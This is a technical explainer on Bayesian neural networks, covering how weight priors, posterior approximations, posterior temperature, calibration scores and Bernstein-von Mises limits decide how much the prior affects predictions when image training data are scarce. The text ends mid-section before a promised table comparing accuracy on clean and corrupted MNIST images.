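# Why the choice of prior matters more for Bayesian neural networks when training data are small and high-dimensional

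## Bayesian neural networks, priors and the scores used to judge them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a probability for each possible label. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network uses a probability distribution over all possible settings and averages its predictions over that distribution. Much of the interest in this approach comes from the overconfidence of ordinary networks. Many different settings can fit the same training images but give different predictions for new ones, and a single trained network doesn't show these differences.

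Anyone using a Bayesian neural network must choose a prior, which specifies how probable each setting of the weights is before seeing any training data. The prior's influence fades as labelled examples accumulate, so the choice matters most when there are few of them.

### Bayes' rule for the weights

Write w for the weights and D for the training data, a set of images with their labels. Bayes' rule is then

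p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

The prior is p(w). The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels. For a classifier, it is the product of the probabilities assigned to the correct label of each training image. The posterior, p(w | D), is the distribution over weights after training. The denominator p(D), called the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It does not depend on w, so it does not affect the relative probabilities of different weights, but it is useful for comparing models, or two priors for the same model.

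The usual prior is the isotropic Gaussian, in which every weight has an independent normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. It is popular largely because it is convenient. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) points out that its mathematics is well understood but that no theory shows it is better than the alternatives.

To predict the label y of a new image x, a Bayesian network averages over the posterior:

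p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

To approximate the posterior predictive, one draws several weight settings from the posterior, runs the image through each resulting network and averages their output probabilities. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to two networks, both of which label every training image correctly. For a new photograph, one gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.15. The posterior predictive probability of "cat" is 0.55, which reflects the uncertainty that the training images leave about whether the photograph shows a cat.

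The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the single weight setting with the highest posterior density, and it would give just one of those two numbers. Most people who train networks have computed something like it without using the name. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Laplace Redux* that a Gaussian prior with variance γ² adds ordinary weight decay, a penalty of ‖w‖²/(2γ²), to the training loss. A smaller prior variance means stronger decay. A network trained with weight decay therefore already has a prior, but its predictions use only the peak of the posterior.

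### From a prior on weights to a prior on functions

People rarely have beliefs about the value of an individual weight, but they do have beliefs about the function a network should compute. For example, they expect that a cat moved three pixels to the left is still a cat, and that a classifier should not give every picture the same label. For a given architecture, each draw of the weights w from their prior gives one function from images to label probabilities, so a prior on weights determines a distribution over functions, called the function prior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, argue that this is the prior that matters, since predictions depend on the weights only through the function they produce.

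Much of a Bayesian neural network's prior over functions comes from its architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so shifting a pattern in the input shifts the layer's output, whatever weights are drawn from the prior. A fully connected layer with the same Gaussian prior lacks this regularity because each pixel has its own weights.

A reasonable-looking prior on weights can also produce strange functions. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew all the weights of a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. They then ran the training images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, through each network. A typical draw put high probability on the same few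 classes for every image. Yet the prior predictive, estimated by averaging the probabilities over 100 draws, was close to uniform across the ten classes. The average does not show the preferences of individual draws, so checking a prior by simulation requires looking at single draws as well as the mean.

Researchers disagree about how to respond. Vincent Fortuin's review *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) gives reasons to doubt the often repeated view that Gaussian weight priors are good enough and that a modeller's assumptions belong in the architecture. Izmailov and colleagues mostly favour putting assumptions in the architecture, because the details of the weight prior had only a minor effect in their experiments. But those experiments used tens of thousands of training examples, and one would expect a prior to matter least with that much data.

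### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly, because the integrals run over every weight at once. Five kinds of approximation recur in the literature.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over a landscape whose low ground is the region of high posterior density. It gives the particle random pushes and records its position at intervals. An accept-or-reject step corrects for errors in the simulation, so the recorded positions are draws from the true posterior if the run is long enough. This takes an enormous amount of computation. For CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues used the equivalent of 60 million passes of standard training over the data.

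Stochastic-gradient sampling takes similar steps, but it estimates the slope from a small batch of training images and adds noise so that the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at its peak. It usually omits the accept-or-reject step to keep the computation manageable, which introduces a slight bias.

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It takes a distribution from a simple family and adjusts its parameters to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. The common "mean-field" version gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, so it cannot represent correlations between weights.

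The Laplace approximation finds a MAP estimate and centers a Gaussian on it, using the curvature of the log posterior there to set the Gaussian's width. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the log posterior curves sharply and wide where it is flat. The full version covers all the weights and needs a matrix whose size grows with the square of their number, so software simplifies the matrix. The last-layer version fixes every earlier layer at its MAP value and treats only the final layer as uncertain. This takes little computation, but the prior on the earlier layers' weights then acts only as weight decay.

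An ensemble averages the predictions of a handful of networks, each trained in the ordinary way from a different random start. The networks tend to end up in separate regions of high posterior density, whereas a variational or Laplace Gaussian approximation usually describes only one such region.

Izmailov and colleagues compared methods that need less computation against HMC, using a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method's top label matches HMC's. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of label probabilities, averaged over test images, so zero means identical predictions.

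| Method | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one run against two others) | 94.01% | 0.074 | 89.64% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical step size | 92.67% | 0.099 | 89.63% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 91.54% | 0.110 | 89.32% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.52% | 0.115 | 88.49% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.75% | 0.136 | 86.45% |
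| One ordinary network | 85.48% | 0.190 | 83.44% |

Stochastic-gradient sampling comes closest to HMC. The ensemble is about as close as the plainer variant of stochastic-gradient sampling, and mean-field variational inference is much further away. The comparison did not include the Laplace approximation, but Izmailov and colleagues expect any Gaussian around a single peak to miss much of the posterior, because their HMC samples passed through regions with complicated, non-Gaussian shapes. HMC was also imperfect, since separate runs made similar predictions but did not fully agree on some of the weights.

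A method that approximates the posterior closely does not necessarily predict well. When Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the test images with noise, blur and other distortions, HMC's accuracy fell to 70.91%, while the ensemble's fell only to 76.99%. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that large ensembles of ordinary networks matched or outperformed ensembles of Bayesian ones on test data resembling the training data. But a close approximation matters for judging a prior, because a crude one may itself cause a bad result or keep a difference between two priors from affecting the predictions.

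### Posterior temperature

Many papers alter the posterior before using it. They raise it to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

T is the posterior temperature, and the likelihood and prior are both raised to the power 1/T. At T = 1, the result is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Below 1, the distribution sharpens around its peaks, and as T approaches zero only the MAP estimate is left. Setting T = 0.1 has the same effect on the likelihood as including every training image ten times. It also narrows the prior, reducing a Gaussian's variance from γ² to 0.1γ². A good score at T = 0.1 therefore can't be credited entirely to the prior named in the paper. Some researchers apply the exponent to the likelihood alone, so their temperatures are not directly comparable with temperatures applied to both terms.

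In theory, T = 1 should predict best if the prior and likelihood are right and the inference is exact. But Wenzel and colleagues found that a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 became markedly more accurate once T dropped below 1/10, and that a second network, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, did best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2. They named this the cold posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues saw little sign of it when they used HMC and trained without artificially varied copies of the images. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that its strength depends heavily on the inference method. It was pronounced for mean-field variational inference and weaker for ensemble-like methods that push their member networks apart. Proposed causes include the prior, the likelihood, the handling of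 training images and the approximate inference.

### Accuracy, NLL and ECE

Accuracy is the share of test images for which the label with the highest predicted probability is correct. It does not depend on how high that probability was.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes it into account. For each test image, take the probability the network gave to the correct label, take minus its natural logarithm, and average over the n test images:

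NLL = −(1/n) Σ ln p(correct label)

The negative log-likelihood is 0.105 when a model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9, 0.693 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.605 when it is 0.01. Lower is better. Some papers call this score test cross-entropy, and others report the log-likelihood, which has the opposite sign.

Assigning equal probability to every class gives a baseline score of ln 10 = 2.303 for 10 classes and ln 100 = 4.605 for 100 classes, whatever the test images are. A network can label more than half of a ten-class test set correctly and still score worse than 2.303 if it is confident enough when it is wrong.

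Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It is calculated by grouping predictions with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

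Take ten predictions. Four have an average confidence of 0.95, and three of the four are correct, so accuracy in that group is 0.75 and the gap is 0.20. The other six have an average confidence of 0.40 and three are correct, which makes an accuracy of 0.50 and a gap of 0.10. Then

ECE = (4/10 × 0.20) + (6/10 × 0.10) = 0.14

When the predictions are grouped, the model is overconfident on the first four and underconfident on the other six. These errors nearly cancel when all ten are averaged together, so calibration looks almost perfect, with an average confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.60.

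A useless classifier can still have a low ECE. Arbel and colleagues note that a classifier that guesses at random, and outputs the overall class frequencies as its probabilities, gets a perfect score of zero. On a balanced ten-class test set, its confidence is always 10% and it is right 10% of the time. ECE should therefore be reported with accuracy or NLL.

The "temperature" in temperature scaling is easily confused with T but unrelated to it. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's raw outputs by a constant, chosen on held-out images, to improve calibration. According to Arbel and colleagues, a Laplace network is clearly better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart if such recalibration is treated as creating a new model, but only marginally better if it is part of the score for every method.

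### The image datasets

The cost of Bayesian inference keeps most experiments on small, standard image collections. Four of them matter here.

- MNIST: handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels, 10 classes, 60,000 training images.
- SVHN: digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, in colour, 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes, 73,257 training images.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes, 50,000 training images.
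- CIFAR-100: colour photographs of the same size and number, divided into 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images for each.

None of these datasets is small, so a small-data experiment has to use a subset. For example, ten images per class from CIFAR-10 give 100 labelled examples, each with 3,072 colour values, to fit the roughly 270,000 weights of a ResNet-20.

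## Estimating how much the prior will count

The usual argument that the prior fades starts from the logarithm of Bayes' rule, which turns the product into a sum:

log p(w | D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) + log p(w) + constant

The log-posterior includes one likelihood term for each of the n training examples and a prior term that does not grow with n. If one setting of the network's weights fits the data slightly better than another, by the same average amount per example as n increases, its lead in log-likelihood grows in proportion to n while the difference in log-prior stays fixed. The prior's influence relative to the data therefore falls as 1/n.

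That account is nearly complete for a model with one parameter. A network is more complicated because its log-prior is a sum over all the weights, and because some changes to the weights do not increase the log-likelihood per example, however many examples there are.

### One parameter

Suppose a trial succeeds with some unknown probability, and the prior for that probability is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which has mean a/(a + b). After k successes in n trials, the posterior mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n), so the prior has the same effect on the posterior mean as a + b extra trials, a of them successes. Beta(1,1) is flat between 0 and 1, while Beta(10,10) puts most of its probability near one half.

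| Prior | Posterior mean after 8 successes in 10 | Posterior mean after 800 successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.75 | 0.799 |
| Beta(10,10) | 0.60 | 0.794 |

The observed success rate is 80% in both columns. After ten trials, switching priors moves the estimate by 0.15, which is more than the posterior's standard deviation under either prior (0.12 and 0.09). After 1,000 trials, it moves the estimate by 0.005, less than half a standard deviation. The Beta(10,10) prior carries as much weight as 20 trials, so it supplies 20/30 of the weight in the posterior mean after ten trials and 20/1,020 after 1,000.

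### The number of weights

With an isotropic Gaussian prior of variance γ², the log-prior is −Σⱼ wⱼ²/(2γ²) plus a constant, where j runs over the d weights. For weights drawn from the prior, each term averages one half in magnitude, so the sum is about d/2 in magnitude, or about 135,000 for a ResNet-20's 270,000 weights. By comparison, a ten-class classifier can gain at most n ln 10 in log-likelihood over uniform guessing on n training images, which is about 230 for 100 images and 115,000 for the full CIFAR-10 training set.

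This suggests that the prior's influence depends on d/n and not on 1/n alone, but the comparison is too crude to measure that influence. Nearly every draw from the prior has a penalty close to 135,000, with a standard deviation of only about 370, so most of the penalty is the same from one draw to the next.

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that as a network's layers widen and the training set stays fixed, the exact posterior over functions converges to the posterior of a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The proof assumes the usual set-up, in which the prior variance of each weight shrinks as its layer widens. The limit still depends on the training data even though d/n grows without bound, so d/n is not the right measure of how much the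 prior will count.

Approximate inference can hide how much the prior matters. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2021) showed that under mean-field variational inference, the average function of a network with one hidden layer converges to zero as the layer widens, whatever the training labels are.

### Many directions

A better estimate treats each direction in weight space separately. Linear regression illustrates this with exact formulas. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, and each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1. Rotating the axes so that the inputs are uncorrelated across the training set splits the problem into d separate problems with one weight each.

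In a direction where the inputs have variance s², the curvature of the log-likelihood is ns² and the curvature of the log-prior is 1. The posterior's curvature is their sum, ns² + 1, and its variance is the reciprocal of that. Its mean is the least-squares estimate multiplied by

data's share = ns²/(ns² + 1)

The posterior mean equals the least-squares estimate when the share is 1 and the prior mean when the share is 0. The share is also the fraction by which the data reduce the prior variance.

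| Input variance s² | Data's share at n = 50 | Data's share at n = 50,000 | n at which the share is one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | about 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.998 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

The prior's share, 1/(ns² + 1), falls as 1/n once ns² is well above 1, but reaching that point takes 10,000 times as many examples in the bottom row as in the top one. In the same model, fifty examples therefore make the prior's share small along one direction but barely reduce it along another. Images have many low-variance directions because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

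With noise variance σ² and prior variance γ², the share becomes ns²/(ns² + σ²/γ²). Halving the prior variance therefore has the same effect on the share as halving the number of examples.

Posterior temperature changes the share only if the exponent applies to the likelihood alone. In that case, at T = 0.1 and n = 50, the share in the middle row rises from 0.33 to 0.83. If the exponent also applies to the prior, the share stays at 0.33.

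In classification, the data's share also depends on how confident the predictions are. Two-class logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. An example with input x adds p(1 − p)x² to the curvature, where p is the predicted probability of one of the classes, compared with x² in the regression above. At p = 0.5, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25, and 50 examples with s² = 1 give the data a share of 0.93. At p = 0.99, the factor is about 0.01 and the share drops to 0.33. When a classifier fits its few training images with near certainty, the likelihood is therefore almost flat. Making the weights larger barely changes the fit, so the prior largely sets their scale.

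### The effective number of parameters

Adding up the data's shares over all directions gives the number of directions that the data fix. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, called it the number of good parameter measurements and credited the framework to Gull and Skilling. Most later work calls it the effective number of parameters or effective dimensionality. For the three directions in the table, it is 1.32 at n = 50 and 2.83 at n = 50,000. For a model with 30 weights, ten directions of each kind, it is 13.2 at n = 50 and 28.3 at n = 50,000.

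The general formula replaces ns² with the curvature of the likelihood. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood at the MAP estimate, and let λⱼ be its eigenvalues, which measure the curvature along d perpendicular directions. With a Gaussian prior of variance γ²,

N_eff = Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + 1/γ²) = d − (1/γ²) trace[(H + I/γ²)⁻¹]

A direction adds nearly 1 to the count if its curvature is far above 1/γ² and nearly 0 if its curvature is far below. More generally, for a Gaussian prior with inverse covariance matrix A, the count is trace[(H + A)⁻¹H]. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) explains that, in a linear model, this is the trace of the matrix that maps the maximum-likelihood weights to the MAP weights.

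According to the same thesis, n examples can constrain at most nc directions in weight space for a model that is linear in its weights and has c outputs. If a linear approximation to a ResNet-20 around its MAP estimate is accurate enough, 100 images in ten classes constrain at most 1,000 of its 270,000 directions. In the remaining directions, the posterior has the same spread as the prior.

MacKay also used the count to choose the prior variance. The variance with the highest evidence satisfies γ² = Σ wⱼ²/N_eff. This is the average squared weight, except that the sum is divided by the number of directions the data fix instead of by d. MacKay later extended the framework to feedforward neural networks.

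In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) used a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to fit a small nonlinear network, with two hidden layers of 20 units, to noisy samples from a curve. As they added data, the effective dimensionality of the curvature rose and that of the posterior's covariance fell, as in linear regression.

For large networks, they computed only the biggest eigenvalues, since most of the others are close to zero. They also warn against comparing N_eff between models with different parameterisations. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, doubling the weights entering a unit and halving those leaving it changes the curvature but not the function. N_eff also depends on the prior being judged, since a broader prior raises it even when the training data are the same.

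### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

A theorem in statistics describes precisely how the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) states it for n independent examples from a model with true parameters w₀. If ŵ is an efficient estimate of w₀, such as the maximum-likelihood estimate, then as n grows, the posterior distribution of √n(w − ŵ) converges in total variation distance to a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance I(w₀)⁻¹. Here I(w₀) is the Fisher information, the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood per example.

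The prior appears nowhere in that limit, so two people who start with different priors end with nearly the same posterior. The reason is that the posterior narrows to a width of about 1/√n, and a continuous prior density is almost constant across so small a region. The theorem needs several conditions:

- The number of parameters stays fixed as n grows.
- The parameters are identifiable, so different values give different predictions, and the Fisher information is nonsingular, so no direction at w₀ is flat.
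- The log-likelihood is smooth enough to look quadratic near w₀, and w₀ is not on the edge of the allowed range.
- The posterior concentrates around w₀ as data accumulate.
- The prior density is continuous and above zero at w₀.

Much of the later research is about how quickly d can grow with n before the result fails. *Bernstein–von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension* (Spokoiny, 2013) proves the result for smooth models when d³/n is small. According to *On the Bernstein-Von Mises Theorem for High Dimensional Nonlinear Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2017), that rate cannot be improved for at least one smooth model.

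*Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich, 2023) relaxed the requirement to n being much larger than d² for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. The bound on the total variation distance is √(d²/n) times a factor that depends on the model. For logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, that factor stays below a constant. For estimating the probabilities of d + 1 categories, it is at least √d, so the bound again requires n to be much larger than d³. Katsevich also cites an earlier result for Gaussian linear regression, where the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic. In that case n only has to be much larger than d, under some conditions on the prior.

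A linear model on CIFAR-10 pixels with a single output has 3,072 weights, so these conditions would require the following:

| Model | Sufficient condition | n must be much larger than |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian linear regression | n ≫ d | 3,072 |
| Logistic regression, normally distributed inputs | n ≫ d² | 9.4 million |
| Smooth models in general | n ≫ d³ | 29 billion |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. When a sufficient condition fails, the theorem can't be used to rule out an effect of the prior, but the failure doesn't prove that there is one.

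Approximate inference does not relax the requirement. *Variational Bernstein-von Mises theorem with increasing parameter dimension* (2025) derives matching growth conditions for variational posteriors and confirms that mean-field approximations tend to be too narrow even when they centre on the right value.

Some results allow far more parameters, but they depend on the choice of prior. In *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for sparse generalized linear models*, Li and Lu (2026) used a spike-and-slab prior, which gives every coefficient some probability of being exactly zero. The posterior then concentrates on the coefficients that really are nonzero and approaches the normal distribution one would get by knowing in advance which ones they were. This holds for logistic regression if the square of the smallest nonzero coefficient exceeds a multiple of log(d)/n. It works because most coefficients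 really are zero and the prior builds in that assumption, which an isotropic Gaussian prior does not.

Neural networks violate the conditions even when n is large. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged, so the weights are not identifiable. Completely different weights can also produce very similar curves, as they did for two fitted networks with three hidden units in an example by Robinson that Lee describes in *Priors for Neural Networks*. The ReLU rescaling described above also creates directions along which the function never changes, and the Fisher information is singular there.

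Lee also points out that a completely flat prior can fail to give a valid posterior, however much data there is. In most statistical models, the likelihood falls to zero as the parameters become extreme, but in a network with logistic hidden units it can level off at a positive constant over an infinite region, because a saturated unit hardly responds when its weights grow further. With a flat prior, the posterior then has infinite total probability. To get a usable posterior, one has to choose a prior that falls away as the weights grow or rule out extreme weights.

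### Weight settings that fit equally well

The form of the argument that survives all this is also the simplest. Divide Bayes' rule for one weight setting by Bayes' rule for another, and the evidence cancels:

p(w₁ | D)/p(w₂ | D) = [p(D | w₁)/p(D | w₂)] × [p(w₁)/p(w₂)]

If both settings give the training data the same likelihood, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. This holds exactly for any n, d and architecture. For example, prior odds of three to one in favour of w₁ remain three to one in the posterior, whether the training set has ten examples or ten million.

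More data helps only if it includes an example on which the two settings' predictions differ. If w₁ gives the correct label of a new image a probability of 0.9 and w₂ gives it 0.3, that image raises the odds in favour of w₁ from 3:1 to 9:1. A thousand more images to which they give the same probabilities would leave the odds at 9:1. The number of training examples, n, is therefore only a rough guide to whether the data can distinguish the candidate settings.

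The same rule applies to groups of weight settings. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* sorts a network's weight settings into classes that produce the same training error, and relates those classes to the sample size and layer widths. If all the settings in a class also have the same likelihood, the prior alone determines how the posterior probability is divided among them. Comparing two functions instead of two weight settings requires adding up the prior probability of all the settings that compute each function. A function that many settings produce can have a large share of the probability even if the prior density at each setting is ordinary.

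### Does the default prior favour networks that generalise?

Gelada and Buckman used the prior-odds argument to criticize Bayesian neural networks in a blog post, *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*. They argue that networks can fit wrong labels as easily as right ones. A large enough network, f_bad, can perfectly fit a training set D together with additional images that have corrupted labels. Both f_bad and the true function f* label every image in D correctly, so both have likelihood 1 on D, and their posterior odds equal their prior odds.

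Suppose the prior is what they call "generalization-agnostic", meaning that it gives f* and f_bad about the same probability. Then the posterior also gives them about the same probability, even though they disagree about images outside D. Enlarging D does not settle the disagreement as long as some badly generalising network also fits the larger set. Such a prior therefore can't reduce uncertainty about any image outside the training set.

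If a prior gives similar density to good and bad solutions that fit the training data equally well, Bayes' rule gives them similar posterior density. Gelada and Buckman suspect that the priors people use are like this, though the point is contested. A Gaussian prior gives similar density to nearby weights, and training moves the weights only slightly from their random starting point, whether the labels are right or corrupted, so good and bad solutions should have similar prior density. Gelada and Buckman suggest that Bayesian networks may work in practice because approximate inference doesn't reach the true posterior. They call this part of the argument speculation, but they conclude that anyone who claims good uncertainty estimates should give evidence that the prior is good.

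*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) answers an earlier version of the criticism by arguing that a vague prior on the weights of a convolutional network gives a prior on functions that is not vague. Wilson agrees that a vague prior placed directly on functions would be disastrous, since it would amount to white noise.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) builds on this by distinguishing two properties of a prior. The prior's support is the range of datasets to which it gives any probability, and its inductive biases are the relative probabilities of those datasets. Fitting random labels shows that a network has wide support, but it doesn't show how the prior divides probability between sensible and senseless labellings.

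They support this with experiments on Gaussian processes as well as neural networks. A Gaussian process trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels reached 100% training accuracy and 10.4% test accuracy, which is about chance level. Trained on the real labels, the same model reached 54.3% test accuracy. So a model flexible enough to fit random labels can still generalize when trained on real ones. Their estimate of the marginal likelihood also fell steadily as they corrupted more of the labels, both for a Gaussian process on two CIFAR-10 classes and for a Bayesian ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

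The marginal likelihood is the right quantity for this dispute. Let E be the correct labels for some new images and E′ a set of corrupted labels for the same images. Then

p(D, E)/p(D, E′) = p(E | D)/p(E′ | D)

If a prior gives more probability to D combined with correctly labelled new images than to D combined with the same images labelled incorrectly, the posterior after training on D will favour the correct labels for those images. A prior of the kind Gelada and Buckman describe would give both combinations the same probability.

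The reply also shows that the argument about nearby weights is incomplete, because it compares the density at individual weight settings, while the posterior over functions depends on the total probability of all the settings that compute each function. If functions that generalise take up a thousand times as much of the weight space as those that don't, the posterior can favour them by a thousand to one even when the density is the same everywhere.

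The evidence suggests that the default prior on a convolutional network favours good functions, but how strongly is much less clear. The experiment estimated the network's marginal likelihood with a Laplace approximation, which describes the region around one peak, and spread the corrupted labels through the training set instead of confining them to new images. A mild preference for good functions may be enough with 50,000 labels but far too weak with 100. Gelada and Buckman's demand for evidence about a particular prior is therefore still reasonable when labels are scarce.

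Wilson and Izmailov also found that parts of the prior fade at different speeds. They gave a ResNet-20 an overly large prior variance of 10, which reproduced the lopsided single draws that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. When they drew weights from the posterior after 10, 100 and 1,000 training examples, the lopsidedness quickly disappeared. They argue that the prior covariance between a network's outputs on different images lasts much longer, and they expect it to affect the posterior even with very large datasets. This covariance describes which images the network treats as similar before training, such as a photograph and a shifted copy. By that account, training data correct an error in the overall scale of the weights more easily than an error in which images the prior treats as similar.

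### Influence on the posterior and influence on predictions

A low effective number of parameters shows that the prior controls much of the posterior, but a different prior would not necessarily change the predictions. The regression example can distinguish these two effects. At a new input, the uncertainty in the prediction is a sum over directions. Each direction contributes its posterior variance multiplied by the square of the input's component in that direction. For a typical input, that square is about s².

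| Input variance s² | Posterior variance of the weight at n = 50 | Contribution to the variance of a typical prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.0067 |
| 0.0001 | 0.995 | 0.0001 |

The prior almost completely controls the weight in the bottom direction, but that weight contributes almost nothing to a typical prediction. Raising its prior variance from 1 to 100 raises its posterior variance from 0.995 to about 67, but raises the total variance of the prediction only from 0.026 to 0.033, a small change compared with the noise variance of 1. The inputs vary so little in this direction that the data cannot determine the weight, and for the same reason the weight hardly affects the prediction.

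Maddox and colleagues proved that in a linear model with an isotropic Gaussian prior, n examples and k > n parameters, the posterior variance equals the prior variance in k − n directions, and moving the weights along these directions leaves every training prediction unchanged. They then tested whether predictions away from the training points also stay the same, using a network with 2,181 parameters trained to classify 1,000 points in two dimensions. Moving the weights a distance of about 10, half the length of the weight vector, within the 500 directions of lowest curvature did not change the label the network gave to any point. Moving them only 0.1 within the three directions of highest curvature visibly shifted the boundary between the classes.

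One way the prior can still affect predictions is through unusual inputs. In the regression example, if a test input had a component of 1 in the bottom direction, 100 times the typical size, that direction alone would add 0.995 to the prediction's variance, nearly all of it from the prior. Adding pixel noise to a photograph can produce such inputs. The two-dimensional experiment could hardly reveal this problem, because 1,000 points cover a plane far more thoroughly than the space of images.

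The other is that small contributions add up. One direction that contributes 0.0001 is negligible, but 3,000 such directions can contribute up to 0.3, more than ten times the total in the table.

In an example from Lee, five priors, each combined with the same network model and the same measurements of ozone against the day of the year, gave visibly different average curves. A strong weight-decay prior produced a very smooth curve, while a flat prior followed many more of the ups and downs in the data. The choice of prior changed predictions within the range of the training data, even with a single input variable. The comparison doesn't rank the priors, because Lee picked some of the settings to show the range of possible behaviour.

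N_eff can therefore show that the prior could matter, but finding out whether it does requires changing the prior, rerunning the inference and comparing the predictions on inputs like those the network will be used on.

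## Finding what a small set of images leaves undetermined

When an image classifier has many inputs but few training images, some patterns of pixels never vary among those images, so the data can't determine how the network should respond to those patterns. New images may contain these patterns, and the prior then affects the predictions. A network with more neurons than it needs can also compute the same function with many different weight settings. The prior determines the relative probabilities of these settings, but this may not matter because they all make the same predictions.

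### A pixel that is always black

The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, which means that their value is zero. In a fully connected network, hidden unit j of the first layer computes

zⱼ = φ(Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from that pixel to the unit, bⱼ is a constant called the bias, and φ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. If a pixel is zero in every training image, its product with the weight is zero whatever the weight's value.

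Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, proved that the posterior of such a weight is exactly its prior, provided that the prior makes it independent of the other weights. The proof is short. Write u for the weight from the black pixel and v for all the other weights. The network's outputs on the training images don't depend on u, so p(D | u, v) = p(D | v). The prior factorises into p(u)p(v), and Bayes' rule gives

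p(u, v | D) = p(u) × p(D | v)p(v)/p(D) = p(u) × p(v | D)

Adding more training images changes nothing as long as the pixel is black in all of them.

The weight is harmless until a test image has a different value at that pixel, perhaps because of camera noise. Each network drawn from the posterior then multiplies this value by a random number and passes the result to the next layer. Under some technical conditions, a single pixel that is bright enough determines which label a sampled ReLU network assigns, regardless of the rest of the image, except when classes are nearly tied.

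The MAP estimate avoids this problem. It maximises p(u)p(v | D), so it puts u at the peak of its prior, which is zero for the usual Gaussian. In ordinary training, the data do not affect the weight, so weight decay shrinks it towards zero and the network ignores the pixel. In the posterior average, however, the same prior adds noise.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay were still fairly robust, because training usually starts from small weights and doesn't change the ones that the training images leave undetermined. Starting from larger weights made the networks less robust to most kinds of image corruption.

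### From single pixels to patterns

Colour photographs rarely have a pixel that is always black, but the result also covers any weighted sum of pixels that stays constant across the training set. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image. Raising the weight on one and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount changes no training prediction, so the data leave the difference between the two weights undetermined.

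This case reduces to that of the black pixel if we rotate the axes of the input space so that one axis is the difference between the two pixels. The rotation doesn't change an isotropic Gaussian prior, and the input along that axis is always zero, so the weight along it has the same distribution after training as before. If the weighted sum is constant but not zero, the undetermined direction also includes the bias.

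Even with all 60,000 training images, MNIST has many patterns of pixels along which the images barely vary. To test how these patterns affect the posterior, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues sampled it with HMC and projected the first-layer weights onto the images' principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns of pixels ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the lowest-variance components, the sampled weights matched the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 lowest-variance components made the HMC predictions less accurate but barely affected the MAP predictions. When noise was added along the 50 highest-variance components, the two methods were similarly robust.

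They also compared a fully connected network's accuracy on clean and corrupted MNIST test images:

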